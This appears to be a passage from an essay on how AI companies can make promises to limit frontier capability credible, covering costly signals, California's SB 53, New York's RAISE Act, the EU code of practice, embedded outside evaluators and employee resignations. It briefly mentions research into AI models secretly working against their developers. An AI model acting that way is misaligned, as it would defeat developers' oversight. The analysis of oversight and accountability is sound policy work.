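On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Four days later, Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In his summary of Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the common limits individually and would not cross one until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

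Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. Within two weeks, Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent figures, "in kind" as he put it. OpenAI had taken a small risk with no guarantee that its rival would reciprocate. The exchange is encouraging, but the companies gave up only information. Keeping to a limit would mean giving up progress, perhaps while a competitor that had not joined caught up.

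Kaplan supported shared measures but thought perplexity alone would make a poor limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model without changing the perplexity measured at the earlier stage of training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). He warned that the leading companies' private models might behave differently, especially if a limit left them no other way to improve. If his estimate applies to them, a company could fully honour the limit for two years and still make about as much progress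 as it would normally make in one.

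## Laws, inspectors and costly signals that make a promise harder to fake

By publishing its perplexity figures, OpenAI helped its competitors a little, so they had more reason to believe it wanted common limits than if it had only said so. Governments can also make a company's promises more believable by fining it for breaking them. Inspectors and employees can help by telling the public what the company is doing or planning.

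### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is an act that shows an agent's intentions because an agent without those intentions would lose too much by doing it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argued that governments and companies competing over AI may misread one another and escalate a conflict by accident.

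The report describes four types of signal. Theorists of war had long discussed the first two, and the political scientist Kai Quek added the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Type | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
| **Sunk costs** | At once, whatever it does later | Building large test facilities |
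| **Installment costs** | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| **Reducible costs** | At once, but later conduct can earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Not every costly signal keeps a feigner out. With the payoffs used for Gauthier's argument, being trusted once is worth 1/3 to an honest person and 2/3 to a cheat, so a cheat will pay any sunk cost that an honest person would pay for a single bargain. Sunk costs work better if people meet repeatedly and exclude known cheats. An honest person who expects ten bargains gains 3.33 from being trusted, while a cheat who defects in the first gains only 0.67, so an entry fee of 1 deters only the cheat. But a patient cheat who behaves well in nine bargains and defects in the tenth gains 3.67, so he would pay a higher entry fee than the honest person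 would.

Tied hands are a better defence against the patient cheat, because they penalise him only if he defects. Exploiting a partner brings him 1/3 more than cooperating, so a penalty above 1/3 removes the temptation if others always discover the breach. If they discover it half the time, the penalty must exceed 2/3. A reducible cost can work the same way. If Ruth leaves a deposit with the miller and gets it back after helping Tom, she loses little by keeping her promise but loses the deposit if she breaks it. Installment costs are less useful against someone who plans to leave early, unless he can't escape the later payments.

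Imbrie and colleagues gave the example of Anthropic, which had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They treated the lost revenue as an installment cost and the delay as a signal of restraint. The delay probably did signal restraint, since a company that cared only about revenue would hardly have waited. But it showed only that Anthropic's leaders valued restraint more than the revenue they expected to lose at the time, and by 2026 a pause would have cost them far more.

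Signals can also conflict with other aims. CSET mentions tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and warns that signals sometimes confuse their audience. A company that publishes details of its models to prove its good faith may help thieves or rivals.

### What the law punishes

A company that only announces a promise sets its own penalty for breaking it, apart from the damage to its reputation. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have now added legal penalties.

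California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer

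- fails to publish a framework, or does not follow the one it has published;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks, how it manages them, or whether it complies with its framework;
- fails to report a serious safety incident.

A false statement is not punishable if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, cut the fines and brought the act close to California's law. The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

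The European code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the act, or that gives regulators incorrect or misleading information, but it cannot fine a company only for departing from the code.

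| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **After rewriting its framework, a company must** | Publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Do much the same | Under the code, send regulators the new text within five working days and explain the changes |

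The American penalties are tiny compared with the sums at stake. A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that SB 53 covers. The European maximum is about eleven days' revenue for a large company. Its managers would certainly notice a fine of that size, but they might still accept it to win a race.

SB 53 does cover the most careless breaches. If xAI had released a model after January 2026 that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, it would have risked a penalty for not following its framework. Ambiguous promises are harder to enforce. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on the ambiguity of its framework. A company with vague rules therefore runs less legal risk than one with precise rules, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

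The law also treats a feigner more harshly than someone who keeps the option to defect. California's Civil Code has long counted "a promise, made without any intention of performing it" as a form of deceit. A company that published a promise to pause after deciding not to keep it would probably also be making a misleading statement under SB 53. A company that had not decided what it would do could more plausibly claim good faith. Telling the two apart in court would require evidence of what the company's managers intended, such as emails or minutes.

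### Rewriting the promise first

Critics of these laws point out that a company may change its framework before a promise becomes hard to keep. Suppose a framework requires a developer to pause if a model passes a certain test, and in March the managers expect the next model to pass it in April. If they delete the requirement in March and publish the new framework with a justification, they can carry on in April without breaking any rule, because they are following the framework then in force. Companies have 30 days to publish a change, so one may even be able to change its rules, release a model and explain the change afterwards, although a court might hold that the last published version still applied.

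This gap is smaller than it first looks, because the company can't break the promise first and rewrite it later, or make a major change secretly. It also has to give reasons, and it risks a penalty if those reasons are misleading. So SB 53 lets a company abandon its promises, but only openly, which makes doing so more embarrassing.

Nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and regarded its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can evidently leave its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

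A European regulator has more grounds to challenge a company that weakens its framework. The AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk whatever their frameworks contain, so a company that deletes a safeguard still has that duty. The code also commits signatories to decide in advance which risks are acceptable and not to proceed if a model exceeds them. Regulators can argue that a revised framework is no longer adequate. But they would have to win that argument against a company that knows far more about its models than they do, and their power to impose fines dates only from August 2026.

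### Inspectors inside the companies

Fines deter only if somebody discovers the breach. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in a model's development.

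In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

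The arrangements that followed differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| **Access** | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Agreed models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| **What the company can do to a report** | Require redactions of sensitive information, but not veto findings | Request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Request redactions, and bar results on models used only internally |
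| **What the evaluator can do** | Publish, and disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Publish, and explain how the limits affected its conclusions | The same, and give a board committee the full findings |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in them. METR still has more independence than it did before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic didn't remove anything.

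OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

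Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee who wants to reveal a hidden plan would need either the company's confirmation or documents.

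Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. The public could reach that conclusion within days because the assessors were free to describe their terms. By contrast, outsiders did not learn that the Superalignment team was short of computing power until after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

### What METR found, and what it could publish

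METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows the value and limits of this access. METR staff worked there from August to late October and interviewed employees about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

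Anthropic's duty to delay depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure was probably lower but might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

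The public statement was not false, and Anthropic had some reason for it. But anyone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from the line than its own staff did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

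Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence but did not think Anthropic's own evidence established it.

The public has to take much of the November report on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be right, and it is awkward for people who worry about the race to reject, because they should not want it to speed up. But the same reason applies to nearly everything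 an outsider would need to check the result.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research. A similar figure for OpenAI would have settled the argument about its pledge of 20 per cent.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access. It criticised Anthropic anyway, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator that needs permission to return will always have some reason to soften its criticism.

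Even a fully independent inspector sees only what exists at the time. He can find out whether a company is running the tests it promised, and he may find a memo about abandoning them. He is therefore more likely to expose a company that is feigning commitment than one that has kept its options open. He could still check whether preparations are missing, such as a plan for paying staff during a promised pause.

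### When employees leave

Employees may know things that inspectors don't, including what managers say in private. Some resign and speak publicly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

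Resigning in protest is a costly signal, since people who leave give up a large salary and the chance to influence the company from inside. It is good evidence that they believe what they say, but a single resignation is only weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of leaving in protest in any year even if the company behaves well. The chance that at least one will leave in protest that year is then 63 per cent. If the company behaves badly and each employee's chance rises to 1 in 500, at least one such resignation is almost certain. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of bad behaviour only from 50 to about 61 per cent after learning that somebody had left.

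Who leaves and how specific their complaint is matter more. Robinson's job let him see unusually well how OpenAI described its safety work, so his departure should count for more than that of an engineer in another department. But outsiders can't easily check whether a culture is broken, and OpenAI's reply can be true even if it is, since the company did slow down in August. A former employee who could say that managers had refused a particular test on a particular date would give outsiders something to investigate.

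SB 53 makes such disclosures safer. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Because these protections make speaking up less risky, a complaint is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation. But the authorities should receive more complaints, and receive them earlier, while the employees still have access to the facts.

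### Whether a company bound from outside has to be sincere

Kavka excluded outside incentives from the toxin puzzle because they would give you an ordinary reason to drink. Fines give a company the same kind of reason to keep a promise. If breaking the promise would cost the company more than it would gain, even a straightforward maximizer can sincerely intend to keep it, and its partners don't need to know anything about its character.

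The penalty has to be large enough, though. In the earlier example of a company with a reputation to lose, future trust is worth 90, and the gain from defecting reaches 128 in period 15. These are the fines that would remove the temptation at that point:

| Chance that outsiders discover the breach | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,190 |
| 50% | About 167 |
| 100% | About 38 |

If inspectors raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 100 per cent, a government could deter the company with less than a quarter of the fine. Smaller fines are still useful if the company cares somewhat about keeping its word. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery and no fine, it would have to value its word at about 83 to resist the temptation. A fine of 100 reduces that to about 33. Stronger outside penalties can therefore make up for weaker sincerity, and stronger sincerity for weaker penalties.

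But no rule covers everything a developer may have to decide. A company that obeys only because of the penalties will do as it likes in cases the rules don't cover, much as Goodman's mimics cooperated only with partners who would catch them. It also has a reason to weaken the penalties, by lobbying for a softer law or asking its inspectors to leave. A sincere company has less to fear from a strict rule because it expects to do most of what the rule requires anyway.

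A company's support for rules that would bind it can itself be a costly signal. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Inviting METR in leaves Anthropic free to end the arrangement. Backing a law that took away this freedom would be stronger evidence of its intentions.
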